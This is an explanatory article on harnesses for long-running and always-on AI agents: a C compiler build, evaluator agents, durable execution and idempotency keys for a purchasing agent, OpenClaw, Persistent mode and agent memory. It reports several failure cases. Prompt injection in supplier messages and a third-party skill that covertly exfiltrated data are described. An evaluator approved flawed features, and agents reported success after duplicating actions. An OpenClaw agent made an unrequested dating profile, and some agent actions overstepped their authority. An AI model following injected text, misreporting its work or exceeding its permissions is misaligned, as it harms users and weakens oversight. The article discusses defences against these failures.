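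The compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It compiles several large programs, including the database SQLite and the game Doom. It can't produce code compact enough for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, so it uses GCC for that part. Its own assembler and linker, which carry out the last stages of building a program, were still unreliable. The code it generates runs more slowly than code from GCC with all optimisation turned off. Toward the end of the project, new features and fixes frequently broke existing features, and Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

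Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code. According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner was generally impressed and argued that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates implementation.

The agents wrote all of the compiler's code, but a person wrote the tests and changed them as the work went on. C suits this method unusually well because it has decades of test suites and a trusted compiler to compare against. The agents had no internet access, though the model had almost certainly seen the source code of other C compilers in training. A project with vaguer requirements and no reference version would be a harder test.

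### Planner, generator and evaluator

Most applications have nothing like GCC to check against. The next version of Anthropic's harness used a second agent to check the work. Rajasekaran had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre (*Harness design for long-running application development*, 2026). A separate evaluator tends to be lenient too, since it is also a language model, but Rajasekaran found it much easier to make an evaluator strict than to make an agent critical of its own output.

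He tried this first on web page design. One agent, the generator, built a page. The evaluator opened it in a browser, scored it for design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and wrote a critique for the next attempt. Runs had 5 to 15 rounds and lasted up to four hours. Scores generally rose before levelling off, though Rajasekaran regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one. Even the first page, before any feedback, was noticeably better than one made without the criteria in the prompt, so part of the improvement came from telling the generator what good design meant.

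For complete applications, Rajasekaran added a planner that expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The specification described what the product should do and left out most technical detail, so that an early mistake would not spread through the whole build. The generator then worked in "sprints", one feature at a time. Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal. The two exchanged files until they agreed. After the sprint, the evaluator used the running application as a person would and graded it on several criteria. If any score was below the threshold, the work went back to the generator.

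Rajasekaran gave this harness and a single agent, both using Opus 4.5, the same one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games. The single agent finished in 20 minutes for $9. Its program looked reasonable, but the games didn't respond to the controls. The full harness took six hours and cost $200. Its planner specified 16 features over ten sprints, and Rajasekaran could play the resulting game, although his character sank into platforms and got stuck behind a wall.

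The evaluator's reports explain some of the difference. The agreed tests were detailed, with 27 for the level editor alone, and the failures the evaluator found were specific. A tool meant to fill a rectangle placed tiles only at the start and end of the drag. A request to reorder animation frames failed because the server read the word "reorder" as a frame number. In early runs, though, the evaluator would find a real problem, reason that it was minor and approve the feature anyway. Rajasekaran read its logs and revised its prompt over several rounds until its grades seemed reasonable to him.

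The comparison is still hard to interpret, because the full harness used about 22 times more money and 18 times more time than the single agent. A single agent with $200 might have fixed the controls, particularly if the harness had sent it back to play the game. A developer could also have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best result. The experiment included neither condition, so it can't separate the effect of the three roles from that of a larger budget.

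### Harness parts that newer models no longer needed

Rajasekaran argues that every component of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date. The clearest example is what Anthropic calls "context anxiety", Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be near the end of its context window. Compaction didn't fix this, because the same session continued with a shortened history. Resetting to a new session with a written handover fixed the problem, but used more tokens and added delay and complexity. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't wrap up early, so Rajasekaran removed the resets and ran one continuous session with compaction.

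He then looked for other parts to remove. His first attempt cut so much at once that performance fell and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so he went back to removing one at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work, and the generator no longer needed sprints with the new model. The table shows how the design changed.

| | November 2025 | First redesign | Simplified redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
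| Model | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
| Context | New session for each feature | Continuous, with compaction | Continuous, with compaction |
| Plan | Initializer's feature list | Planner's specification | Planner's specification |
| Division of work | One feature per session | One feature per sprint | One long build |
| Checking | Coding agent tests its own work | Evaluator after each sprint | Evaluator after each build |

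The planner stayed because the generator built a less ambitious application without it. The evaluator became optional because it only added cost on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still caught real faults in harder work.

Rajasekaran tested the simplified harness with a request for music production software that runs in a browser.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 min | $0.46 |
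| Build, round 1 | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| Evaluation, round 1 | 9 min | $3.24 |
| Build, round 2 | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Evaluation, round 2 | 7 min | $3.09 |
| Build, round 3 | 11 min | $5.88 |
| Evaluation, round 3 | 10 min | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

The three evaluations cost $10.39, about 8% of the total, but the two further rounds of building cost $42.77. This extra work fixed substantial problems. After the first round, users couldn't drag audio clips along the timeline, and after the second, the record button switched on and off without recording anything. In the final version, Rajasekaran could compose a short piece by giving instructions to an agent inside the program. The music was poor. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could check that the controls worked but not how the result sounded.

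The total is lower than the $200 for the game maker, but the two runs built different products with different models, so the lower cost is weak evidence about the harness.

Later that year, Anthropic made a similar cut to its main product, Claude Code. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the standing instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. It replaced a rule to write almost no comments in code, for example, with one to match the surrounding code. Old rules could do harm as well as waste space, because some contradicted each other or the user's request, and the model had to work out which to follow.

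This is better evidence than a single build because it rests on a set of tests. But Anthropic had written some of the old rules to prevent rare disasters such as deleted files, and such disasters could become slightly more common without changing the average score on coding tasks.

### Managed Agents

In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani estimates that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a script and a JSON file. He thinks the large companies mostly add what makes such agents recoverable, secure and observable. Anthropic began selling this as a hosted service in April 2026.

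Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains the design. At first the company put the harness, the session record and the sandbox where Claude runs code in one container. If the container failed, the session was lost, and engineers struggled to investigate because the container often held a customer's data. The container also held passwords and access tokens, which an attacker could try to make Claude hand over by slipping instructions into something it read.

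The new design separates these parts. Claude and its harness, which Anthropic calls the "brain", run outside the sandbox and send commands to it as they would to any other tool. The session is a permanent log stored elsewhere, so a new harness can take over after a crash. The code that Claude writes can't access credentials. For outside services, a separate program fetches the credentials and makes the call. Sessions also start faster because they no longer wait for a container they may not need. The median wait for the first token fell by roughly 60%, though this doesn't show that agents complete more tasks.

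The permanent log also makes compaction less risky. When the harness shortens what the model sees, the original events remain in the log, and the agent can retrieve any stretch of them. In Martin's parser example, the failed test would still be there, but a summary that omits the failure would give the agent no reason to look for it.

Anthropic designed the connections between these parts to outlast any particular harness, including the current one, so customers get improvements without rebuilding anything. But two runs of the service a few months apart may use different harnesses even with the same model, so a test result would need a date as well as a model name.

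### Evidence from single builds

Carlini published the compiler's source code, and anyone can use it to compile Linux. This single build is enough to show that Opus 4.6 could produce the compiler with that harness, those tests and $20,000, even without a control group.

A single build is much weaker evidence of how often the same setup would succeed. A system that succeeds only 5% of the time could still succeed on its first attempt, and companies are more likely to write about the attempts that worked. These reports also cover few kinds of task. An agent can run a web application or a compiler and see what breaks, which is harder to do with a legal strategy, for example.

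The reports are weakest at showing which part of the system produced the results. Rajasekaran removed components one at a time, which is the right method, but he judged the results himself and does not report repeated runs across a range of tasks. When an audience member asked Prabaker and Wilson how they compare model and harness combinations, Wilson recommended evaluating each agent on its own job and did not describe a controlled comparison. Anthropic does have some controlled results. On BrowseComp, letting Opus 4.6 filter its tool outputs with code raised its accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%, with the model unchanged.

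Anthropic's staff disagree about when context anxiety ended. The company's written accounts place it in Sonnet 4.5 and say it was gone by Opus 4.5. In the talk, Prabaker attributed it to Opus 4.5 and said it disappeared with Opus 4.6. The two models may have behaved differently in different harnesses, or someone may have misremembered. To decide whether to keep the resets, a developer still using Opus 4.5 would have to run the same tasks with and without them.

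## A purchasing agent whose task lasts for weeks

Carlini's agents worked almost nonstop for two weeks to build the compiler. Many business tasks take that long because the agent has to wait for people. In *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026), Kiran Prakash of the software consultancy Thoughtworks describes Stock Replenisher, an agent that keeps a manufacturer supplied with parts. When the stock of a part falls below a set reserve, the agent asks suppliers for quotes and picks one. If the procurement manager approves the price, the agent sends the order and tracks it until delivery.

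The table shows how one order might go, with invented days and prices.

| Day | Events | Agent running? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stock runs low. The model requests quotes, picks supplier A at $12 a unit and asks the manager for approval. | For a few minutes |
| 1 to 3 | The manager has not answered yet. | No |
| 3 | The manager approves. The model requests the order and the harness sends it, but the server crashes before the reply arrives. | For a few seconds |
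| 3 | Another server restarts the agent. | For a few minutes |
| 3 to 24 | The supplier prepares and ships the goods. | Only when a message arrives |
| 24 | The goods arrive, and the agent closes the task. | Briefly |

If the model and tool calls take ten minutes in total, the agent spends 99.97% of these 23 days waiting. A single process is unlikely to run that long, because servers crash and operators restart them for updates. Progress files, like those in Anthropic's coding harness, help only if the model wrote them before the crash.

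### Recording each step

Prakash's solution is durable execution. The software running the agent saves the result of each step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program starts again from the top, but completed steps return their saved results instead of running again. On day 3, the restarted program retrieves the saved quotes, choice of supplier and manager's approval within moments. The first step it has to carry out is placing the order.

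The same method handles the waits. According to *Determinism during replay*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, the program can stop during a wait and use no computing time. The service starts it again when there is something to do.

*Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) explains that replay works only if the restarted code issues the same commands in the same order as before. Model calls complicate this because the same context can produce a different output. If the restarted program called the model again to choose a supplier and the output was B this time, the agent would order from B even though the manager had approved A.

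*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) therefore recommends logging every model output and tool response. The replay then reads "supplier A" from the log, which also saves a model call. But *LogAct* (2026) points out that durable execution was designed for programs whose steps and undo actions are defined in advance. An agent's model chooses each step as it goes, and that step may have no undo action.

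Banks and shops have long needed software that survives crashes, but agent developers only recently adopted durable execution. Earendil's *Pi Durable* (2026) introduced an experimental durable harness in October, and Vercel's *Making every harness durable* describes a wrapper that lets Claude Code and Codex sessions survive crashes.

### An order whose reply is lost

On day 3, the server crashed after sending the order but before saving the reply. The record therefore shows an unfinished step, and the restarted program runs it again. *Introducing Azure Durable Task for LangGraph agents* (Dresher, 2026) warns developers that steps run "at least once, not exactly once". Repeating a model call costs a little money, but repeating a purchase order could buy the parts twice. If the program instead saved the step as complete before sending the order, a crash in between would leave the parts unordered.

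The agent faces the same uncertainty if the server stays up but the connection times out. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, distinguish three situations that look identical to it, even if it looks up the order and finds nothing. The request may have failed, it may still be in progress, or it may have gone through without appearing in the lookup yet. They used software tasks, such as filing a bug report, but the same logic gives these numbers of purchase orders:

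| Agent's next action | Request failed | Still in progress | Completed, not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again, supplier recognises the repeat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Send again as a new request | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't send again | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Checking before sending again seems like the obvious precaution, but Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that it can't always work. Suppose an agent relies only on what it can observe, and always completes a failed order within time $T$ of the timeout. To do that, it must send the order again by then. Let $\lambda$ be the delay before a completed order shows up in a lookup. If the original order was only slow, and goes through at a time

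$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

after the timeout, the agent has seen exactly what it would have seen if the order had failed. It therefore sends the second order in this case too, and the manufacturer gets both.

Li also tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email and similar work, and counted every action that took effect. When the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of cases, because they checked first. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of cases. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before sending again created a duplicate.

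These rates apply only when the fault occurs, and Li introduced the faults deliberately. If 1% of real orders were delayed in this way, an agent with the 56% rate would duplicate five or six orders in a thousand.

### Making a repeated request harmless

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The supplier's system carries out at most one request per key, and if it receives the same key again, it returns the original result. The agent can then resend the order until it gets a reply, and the manufacturer still gets one delivery.

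Li reran the tests with four of the models after giving every non-repeatable action an optional key. Duplicates of slow requests fell from 61% to 9%. In these tests and a related set, 432 retries reused the original key, and none caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried, for example by adding "-retry1" to it.

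Waiting longer also works if the delay has a known limit. When slow requests always took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%. When the harness attached keys automatically, the result was right in 94% of cases, and the average task took 1.5 simulated minutes instead of 50.

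The harness is a better place than the model to manage keys. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 cases when they called the invalid one a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 when they called it an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. Dresher's integration gives each tool call a lasting ID that the developer can use as the call's key, so the model doesn't have to choose.

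Keys also expire. In Liu and colleagues' setup, the service keeps them for 24 hours, so an agent that crashed on Friday evening and restarted on Monday could no longer rely on its key.

Some suppliers will not support keys. For such cases, Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, recommend asking the outside service whether the request went through and involving a person if that fails. In Li's tests, agents duplicated fewer actions when they had no way to look up whether an action had gone through (13%) than when they had one (about 30%). Agents without a lookup usually asked a human operator, who knew the answer, while agents with one trusted a result that could be out of date.

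### Faults that durable execution does not fix

Prakash lists five further problems under the heading "Durable is not the same as correct". Each can ruin the purchase even if every restart works.

**Outcomes the agent never sees.** A network can deliver one request twice and return a normal confirmation, so the agent has no reason to check. Without keys, this produced duplicates in 74% of cases for the strongest models in Li's tests. Across all the tests, agents reported success in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated an action. A confirmation can also mean only that the supplier has received the order, not that it will fill it. Dresher's *Durable Task in the Real World* (2026) leaves the tracking of uncertain payments to the application, because the runtime can't detect what happened inside another company's system. For the purchasing agent, that could mean comparing its orders with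 the supplier's invoices.

**Facts can change while the agent waits.** Supplier A quoted $12 on day 1 but may charge $14 by day 3. Durable execution does not detect this, because it is designed to return the saved quote without asking again. The agent needs to check the price in a new step just before ordering, or place an order that is valid only at $12. Models often miss such changes. *EnvOS* (2026) cites STT-Arena, a benchmark of changing environments, where acting on out-of-date information was a main cause of failure.

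**New code during a running task.** A team that releases software every working day would make about 16 releases during this order. Suppose one of them adds a credit check on the supplier before the request for approval. An order that began under the old code has the manager's approval as the third entry in its record, but the third step in the new code is the credit check. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* notes that developers can mark a change as compatible with old runs, but the runtime can't verify that they are right. *Solving durable execution's immutability problem*, by Restate, which sells such a runtime, calls safe code updates probably the hardest problem in the field. If the team also switches models, the replay keeps the choices the old model already made, and the new model makes the rest.

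**Memory that the model is not shown.** In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the harness memory $\mu_t$ can contain a fact that is missing from the context $c_t$. For example, the manager might approve the order "only if it arrives by the 20th". The harness can recover that message in full after a restart, but if compaction has removed it from the context, the model may accept a later delivery date. The harness has to put the relevant information in the context when the model needs it, which saving more data does not ensure.

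The agent has to read messages from suppliers, and a message could contain an instruction to raise the quantity or pay into a different account. If the model follows it, durable execution will record the result and continue from there. A harness can limit the damage by tying the manager's approval to a specific supplier, quantity, price and account, and refusing any order that differs. This check has to run in ordinary code, because a model that had read the message might get the comparison wrong too.

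Undoing a mistake is often harder than preventing it. The agent can try to cancel a second order, but the supplier may already have shipped the parts. Stonebraker and colleagues recommend putting any irreversible step last and splitting a longer task into separate workflows. Stock Replenisher could split ordering and receiving into two workflows, but the harness would have to enforce the split if the model chose the steps.

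### Reasonable responses, wrong result

A purchasing agent can place the same order twice without making an obvious mistake at any step. For example, its first request might time out, and it might look up the order, find nothing and send it again. Someone grading these responses one at a time would probably approve all of them. The duplicate becomes visible only when the first order goes through, possibly after the agent has reported success.

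Li's experiment also measured how much of the variation in duplicates came from the model and how much from the service's rules, such as whether it accepts keys. When an immediate check could show what had happened, the model accounted for 53% of the explained variation and the service's rules for 30%. When an immediate check couldn't show this, the model accounted for 8% and the rules for 81%. A manufacturer worried about slow orders would gain more from a supplier that accepts keys than from a better model.

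The model still matters somewhat in these cases. GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of slow requests, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. These numbers come from simulated services and only twelve types of task, and each task included an instruction to perform every action exactly once. Real tasks often lack that instruction, and without it the weaker models duplicated noticeably more requests.

### Benchmarks with several days or changing facts

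In most agent benchmarks, only the agent changes the environment. *ClawMark* (2026) tests office work spread over two to six simulated days. Each of its 100 tasks gives the agent a file system, email, a calendar, a knowledge base and a spreadsheet. The agent receives a message at the start of each day and works until it finishes that day's part. Between days, the benchmark changes some of the data. It announces about half of these changes and makes the rest silently, so the agent has to recheck the data instead of relying on what it read the day before.

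In one task, the agent handles an insurance claim for fire damage over six days. Partway through, the benchmark overwrites a table of rates without telling the agent. The agent must not approve or reject the claim before the fire department's final report arrives.

Programs check the state of the files and services, so the agent gets no credit for just saying that it sent an email. ClawMark reports both a weighted share of passed checks and the share of tasks with no failed checks. The best score on the first measure was 75.8%, but no model completed more than 20% of the tasks without failing a check.

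ClawMark's days are simulated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got through all 100 tasks in about 22 hours, so the benchmark can test whether an agent notices a changed price, but not whether its process keeps running and its keys stay valid during a real three-week wait.

Other benchmarks cover different parts of the problem. In *Gaia2* (2026), time passes and events happen regardless of what the agent does. *SentinelBench* (2026) tests whether an agent can wait for an event and react to it, but only within ten-minute windows. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) gives agents a series of tasks in each of 18 changing environments. One is close to the purchasing agent's situation on day 3, because the agent has to recover failed requests to outside providers without carrying out any of them twice.

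## Assistants that stay on and act without being asked

A personal assistant's work is ongoing because emails and appointments keep coming, whereas the purchasing agent's work ends when the parts arrive. Osmani uses "long-running execution" for an agent that works for hours or days, and "persistent agency" for one that keeps its identity across tasks and builds up memories of its user. Many such assistants also start work that nobody requested. Their developers must decide when the model runs, what it remembers and what it may do while its user is away.

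### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, a free, open-source harness, brought such assistants to a wide audience. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025 under the name Warelay. He renamed it several times, once after trademark complaints from Anthropic, and settled on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. By March 2 it had 247,000 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. Stars measure interest better than use, and some of the interest came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January. But Tencent and other companies also built services on OpenClaw, and some freelancers and small businesses used it to find customers. In February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project.

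OpenClaw runs on the user's computer and calls a separate model, such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's. The user talks to it through a messaging app such as Signal, Telegram or Discord, where it looks like any other contact. OpenClaw runs the usual agent loop, in which the model can request commands on the computer, edit files, and use the email account or calendar the user has connected.

A timer called the heartbeat lets the agent act when nobody has written to it. In early 2026, it went off every 30 minutes by default. The harness then called the model with a short checklist, which might include looking for urgent email. If nothing needed attention, the model returned a fixed code and the user saw no message. OpenClaw stores its memory in ordinary text files on the same computer, with dated daily notes and a separate file for lasting facts and preferences. The harness loads some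 of this text into later sessions. Users can also install skills, which are folders of instructions for particular tasks, including how to call the necessary tools.

These parts are simple, and none of them changes the model. The same model does nothing between requests when a developer calls it directly, but with a timer and a chat connection it can message its user first. An assistant's initiative therefore depends partly on its harness.

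The access that makes OpenClaw useful also makes mistakes and attacks more harmful. OpenClaw is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text the agent reads contains hidden instructions, as a supplier's message to the purchasing agent might. An agent with access to private files could follow those instructions and send the files to an attacker. Cisco's AI security researchers tested one skill from an outside developer and found that it contained a prompt injection and secretly sent data out. They also criticised the skill repository for not screening submissions properly. In March 2026, the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks.

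Version 2.0, which the foundation released on August 30, made OpenClaw easier to install. In a review, The Register objected that it still stored passwords and access keys unencrypted and did not turn on its sandbox by default.

An agent can also cause trouble without an attacker. Jack Luo, a computer science student, told his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to connect to platforms for agents. He later found that it had made him a profile on an experimental dating site and was screening possible matches. Luo had not asked for this, and he said the profile did not represent him accurately. His instruction was broad enough to allow actions he hadn't thought of.

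Assistants that stay on also have ordinary reliability problems. According to ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent’s Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026), the company Every ran dozens of OpenClaw agents on rented machines. Its staff had to restart crashed agents and log in again whenever access tokens expired. Conversations reset daily, and the agents had several overlapping memory systems. The company replaced the agents with one shared agent on Anthropic's Managed Agents service. The new agent differs in design as well as host, so Every's experience is not a clean comparison of the two systems.

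### One day for an always-on agent

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that such an agent spends most of its time asleep, using no tokens. An event starts a run, the model works in the usual loop, and the run saves a record of what happened. The agent then goes back to sleep. In symbols, if $e_k$ is the event that starts run $k$ and $s_k$ is the stored state at that moment, then

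$$(a_k, s_{k+1}) \sim \text{Run}(e_k, s_k),$$

where $a_k$ stands for the actions the agent takes and $s_{k+1}$ is the state it leaves for the next run.

Anthropic attributes the recent interest in these agents to better judgement in its latest models and to lower costs. Opus 5.5 cost 78% less than Opus 5 per solved task on one benchmark of long coding tasks, and 40% less on typical work. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for judgement.

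The guide names five parts around the loop: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. A made-up example shows what each part could do during a day for Ana, a freelance photographer.

Ana has set a timer to start a run at 7:00. The model reads her calendar and the night's email, finds that a venue has not answered her, and sets a second timer to check again on Thursday. Anthropic added scheduled runs to Managed Agents in June 2026.

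**Event inbox.** Suppose an assistant receives two emails at once. A client wants to move Friday's shoot to Saturday, and the venue confirms Friday. If each email called the agent directly, two simultaneous runs could conflict, and one might accept Saturday while the other confirmed Friday. Anthropic recommends that every source write its events to a lasting list, usually a database table, and that a separate program take them from there. If that program takes them one at a time, the agent can check on the second run what it did on the first. The list also keeps the events if the server crashes.

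**Memory.** The second run starts with a fresh context, so the harness has to load what the model needs, including the first run's note about the client's request and an older note that Ana doesn't work on Saturday mornings. If the harness failed to find the older note, the agent might offer the client a time that Ana would refuse.

**Permissions.** At 11:30, the agent finds that Ana never billed a magazine for a job in May. It is allowed to read her email and write drafts, but it must ask before sending an invoice. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports a similar real case, in which an early tester's agent prepared a forgotten invoice and waited for his approval.

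A harness can enforce such limits in several ways. When OpenAI's dots look for work nobody has assigned, their connections to the user's apps are read-only. Managed Agents can use stored keys that the model never sees in plain text, according to Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026). This protects a key from theft, but the agent could still misuse the service the key gives access to.

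The outbox holds messages for Ana. The invoice needs her decision, so the harness messages her about it immediately and saves less important news for one message at 18:00. Several timed checks in the afternoon find nothing new, so the harness sends no message after them.

The model might run for a total of ten minutes that day. The rest of the time, Ana's assistant exists only as stored data and a few timers. Cloudflare's guide to long-running agents describes agents the same way, as "durable identities, not always-on processes".

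### Persistent mode and Headlong

In Ana's day, most runs began with an outside event or a schedule that she had chosen. OpenAI has tested a design for its coding agent, Codex, that gives the model more control over when it works. In August 2026, Wired reported on a "Persistent mode" in which Codex would keep working until the user put it to sleep. According to Slashdot's summary of the report, *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), the agent would create its own follow-up tasks across sessions, using what it knew about the user.

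*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026) uses the published source code to explain the mechanism. After a task ends, the harness calls the model again without a new request, with standing instructions to look for useful follow-up work. Before each sleep, the model writes down the goal, the current status, what would count as finished, and when to check next. It checks every one to three minutes while something is happening and less often when progress is slow.

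After repairing a failing test, Codex could wake every two minutes until the project's automatic checks had passed, and investigate if one failed. If it noticed the same fault elsewhere in the file, it would have to ask before changing anything outside its original task, because under its instructions persistence does not widen its permissions. But that rule is part of the prompt, so the model could fail to follow it unless the harness also enforced it.

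Persistent mode was still switched off on OpenAI's servers in September, and a spokesperson had said the company had no plans to release it soon. It does not appear to have been released under that name by early December. On September 29, OpenAI released dots, which its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) describes as agents for "ongoing responsibilities". Dots also look for work on their own, but Riley's report on the launch does not connect them with Persistent mode.

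Headlong is a research harness that the Laude Institute and MIT released in August 2026, with a core of fewer than 10,000 lines of code. It repeatedly prompts the model to choose its next thought, given its past thoughts (Laude Institute, *Headlong*, 2026). A thought can lead to an action or only to another thought. When a person sends a message, the harness adds it to the stream of thoughts, and the model may reply at once, later or never.

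Headlong also consists of separate model calls, since each run ends and schedules the next, although the institute describes the agent as never asleep. The three designs differ mainly in what triggers the next call and who chooses the work.

| Design | What starts the next run | Who chooses the work |
|---|---|---|
| Event-driven | A message, another outside event or a timer | Mostly the user or developer |
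| Persistent mode | A time that the model set | The model, within the user's permissions |
| Headlong | The end of the previous run | The model |

These choices greatly affect cost. Suppose every wake-up uses 20,000 tokens. A timer set to every half hour makes 48 calls a day and uses about 1 million tokens. Checking every one to three minutes all day would take 480 to 1,440 calls and use 10 to 29 million tokens. Persistent mode would use less when progress was slow, but its instructions forbid the model from ending a monitoring task on its own, so the total has no natural limit. Laude Institute advises users to give Headlong an access key with a spending cap.

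### When to help and when to stay quiet

The Laude team used its shared Headlong agent, Audel, for several weeks over Slack and other channels. Audel once reviewed two colleagues' unfinished code without being asked and found a hard-coded model name. On its first day, it also sent a team member an unrequested audit of eight old code branches, then wrote again ten minutes later to correct its count. The audit may have been useful, but it interrupted the team member twice. Laude Institute does not report how often such messages helped.

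*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* cites ProAgentBench, a benchmark with over 28,000 real events, on which the best model judged correctly whether to offer help 64.4% of the time. The article suggests that, with frequent wake-ups, this error rate would lead to a steady supply of incidents. The figure doesn't directly support that conclusion, because accuracy depends on how often help was appropriate in the test. When help is rarely appropriate, a model that never offers it would be right almost every time.

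ChatGPT Pulse better illustrates how such features fail. Pulse prepared a personal briefing every morning, and OpenAI withdrew it in June 2026 after nine months. According to the same article, Pulse kept bringing up matters users had resolved weeks earlier and interrupted at the wrong times. Its useful parts became scheduled tasks that users set up themselves.

Small risks also accumulate when an agent runs continuously. The article cites figures from Anthropic in which users approved 93% of an agent's permission requests, while an automatic reviewer missed 17% of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority. If an assistant took 100 actions a day and one in a thousand overstepped, the reviewer would miss one about every 59 days. An afternoon's test would probably not reveal the problem, but a year of use would produce about six misses.

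### Errors, preferences and permissions that last

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) defines an agent as always-on if its current behavior depends on state from earlier tasks. Because this definition is based on memory rather than initiative, it includes a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions, even if the assistant runs only on request. It excludes an agent that a timer starts fresh every morning.

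They argue that keeping state between tasks causes a "qualitative shift" in what a developer has to check. If an agent resets after each task, a clean prompt and properly authorised tool calls are enough to show that it is behaving well, because earlier tasks cannot affect it. If it keeps state, a bad action may result from something that happened months earlier. A stored preference can fill in part of a tool request without anyone noticing, and a saved credential can work long after the user meant it to expire. An old summary can outweigh new evidence because the memory search ranks it higher. An attacker can plant a false memory in one conversation that affects another weeks later, when filtering the prompt is too late.

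Ding and colleagues propose six properties to check for each stored item. Suppose Ana approved one invoice from an equipment rental shop in March, and her assistant noted, "Ana lets me pay the shop's invoices."

| Property | What to check about the note |
|---|---|
| Authority | Whether Ana gave standing permission or the model inferred it from one approval |
| Scope | Whether it covers every amount and every kind of purchase |
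| Mutability | Whether a later instruction can replace it, or a date can end it |
| Provenance | Which message it came from, and when |
| Recoverability | Whether Ana can find and reverse the payments it caused |
| Actionability | Whether the agent treats it as background or as an instruction to pay |

The note could be easy to retrieve and still be dangerous. In May, the shop sends an invoice for ten times the usual amount, and the model finds the note and pays. Most memory tests would count this as a success because the model retrieved the note.

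A simple calculation shows how much correction matters. Suppose an assistant saves $\lambda$ wrong notes a day on average, and each existing wrong note has a chance $r$ of removal per day. Starting from an empty memory, the expected number of wrong notes after $t$ days is

$$E_t = \frac{\lambda}{r}\left(1 - (1-r)^t\right).$$

If the assistant saves one wrong note every 50 days, $\lambda$ is 0.02. When nobody removes notes, the formula reduces to $\lambda t$, and the assistant has about seven wrong notes after a year. If a wrong note lasts 30 days on average, the number levels off at 0.6. Clearing the whole memory every night corresponds to $r = 1$ and lowers the number to 0.02, but it also discards everything useful. The formula underestimates the number if wrong notes lead the model to write more of them.

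On this measure, an agent that resets is at one end of a scale that also includes always-on agents. Testing gives a stronger reason to treat the two as different kinds of system. A resetting agent begins every run from the same state $s_0$, so a developer can test it by varying the event. An always-on agent begins from a state $s_k$ that depends on everything that came before. Ten yes-or-no facts in its memory allow 1,024 starting states for each event. A good result from a new installation may therefore be weak evidence of how the same assistant will perform after six months of use.

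### The comparison with a database

Ordinary software has kept state between runs for decades. A payroll program keeps bank details and login credentials in a database and runs on a schedule without anyone asking. If an employee's account number is out of date, the program will send the salary to the wrong place every month until someone corrects it. Engineers have well-known remedies for such problems, such as access rules, expiry dates, change logs and backups. Always-on agents can use the same technology, and Cloudflare's agents keep some of their state in a standard SQL database.

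This reply is largely right about permissions. A harness can store a permission with an expiry date and check it in code before every action, so the permission stops working on that date regardless of what the agent's notes contain. If an expired permission still works, the developer has made an ordinary software mistake. Short expiry dates interrupt people's work, as Every's staff found when they had to keep renewing tokens, while long ones can leave access in place after it is no longer needed. Developers face much the same tradeoff with any other software.

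The reply is weaker for memories in plain language. The payroll programmer decided in advance that an account number determines where a salary goes and has no other effect. A sentence in an agent's notes can influence any later action the model finds it relevant to, and nobody has a complete list of those actions. Ding and colleagues point out that a lesson about how to do something can overwrite a fact, and that a deleted record can survive in something the agent derived from it. Databases also hold derived copies, but a program can usually rebuild them from the remaining records. With a summary, it may be impossible to tell which sentence came from the deleted message.

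Ding and colleagues are therefore right that an agent with lasting state needs a different safety argument from one that resets. But much of the difficulty comes from letting a model interpret that state freely, which developers can restrict. As with the purchasing agent's orders, Ana's harness could tie her approval to a payee, a maximum amount and an end date, so that the note alone would no longer authorise a payment. This works less well for preferences such as how formal an email should be, since no simple rule can check them.

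### Evidence from longer use

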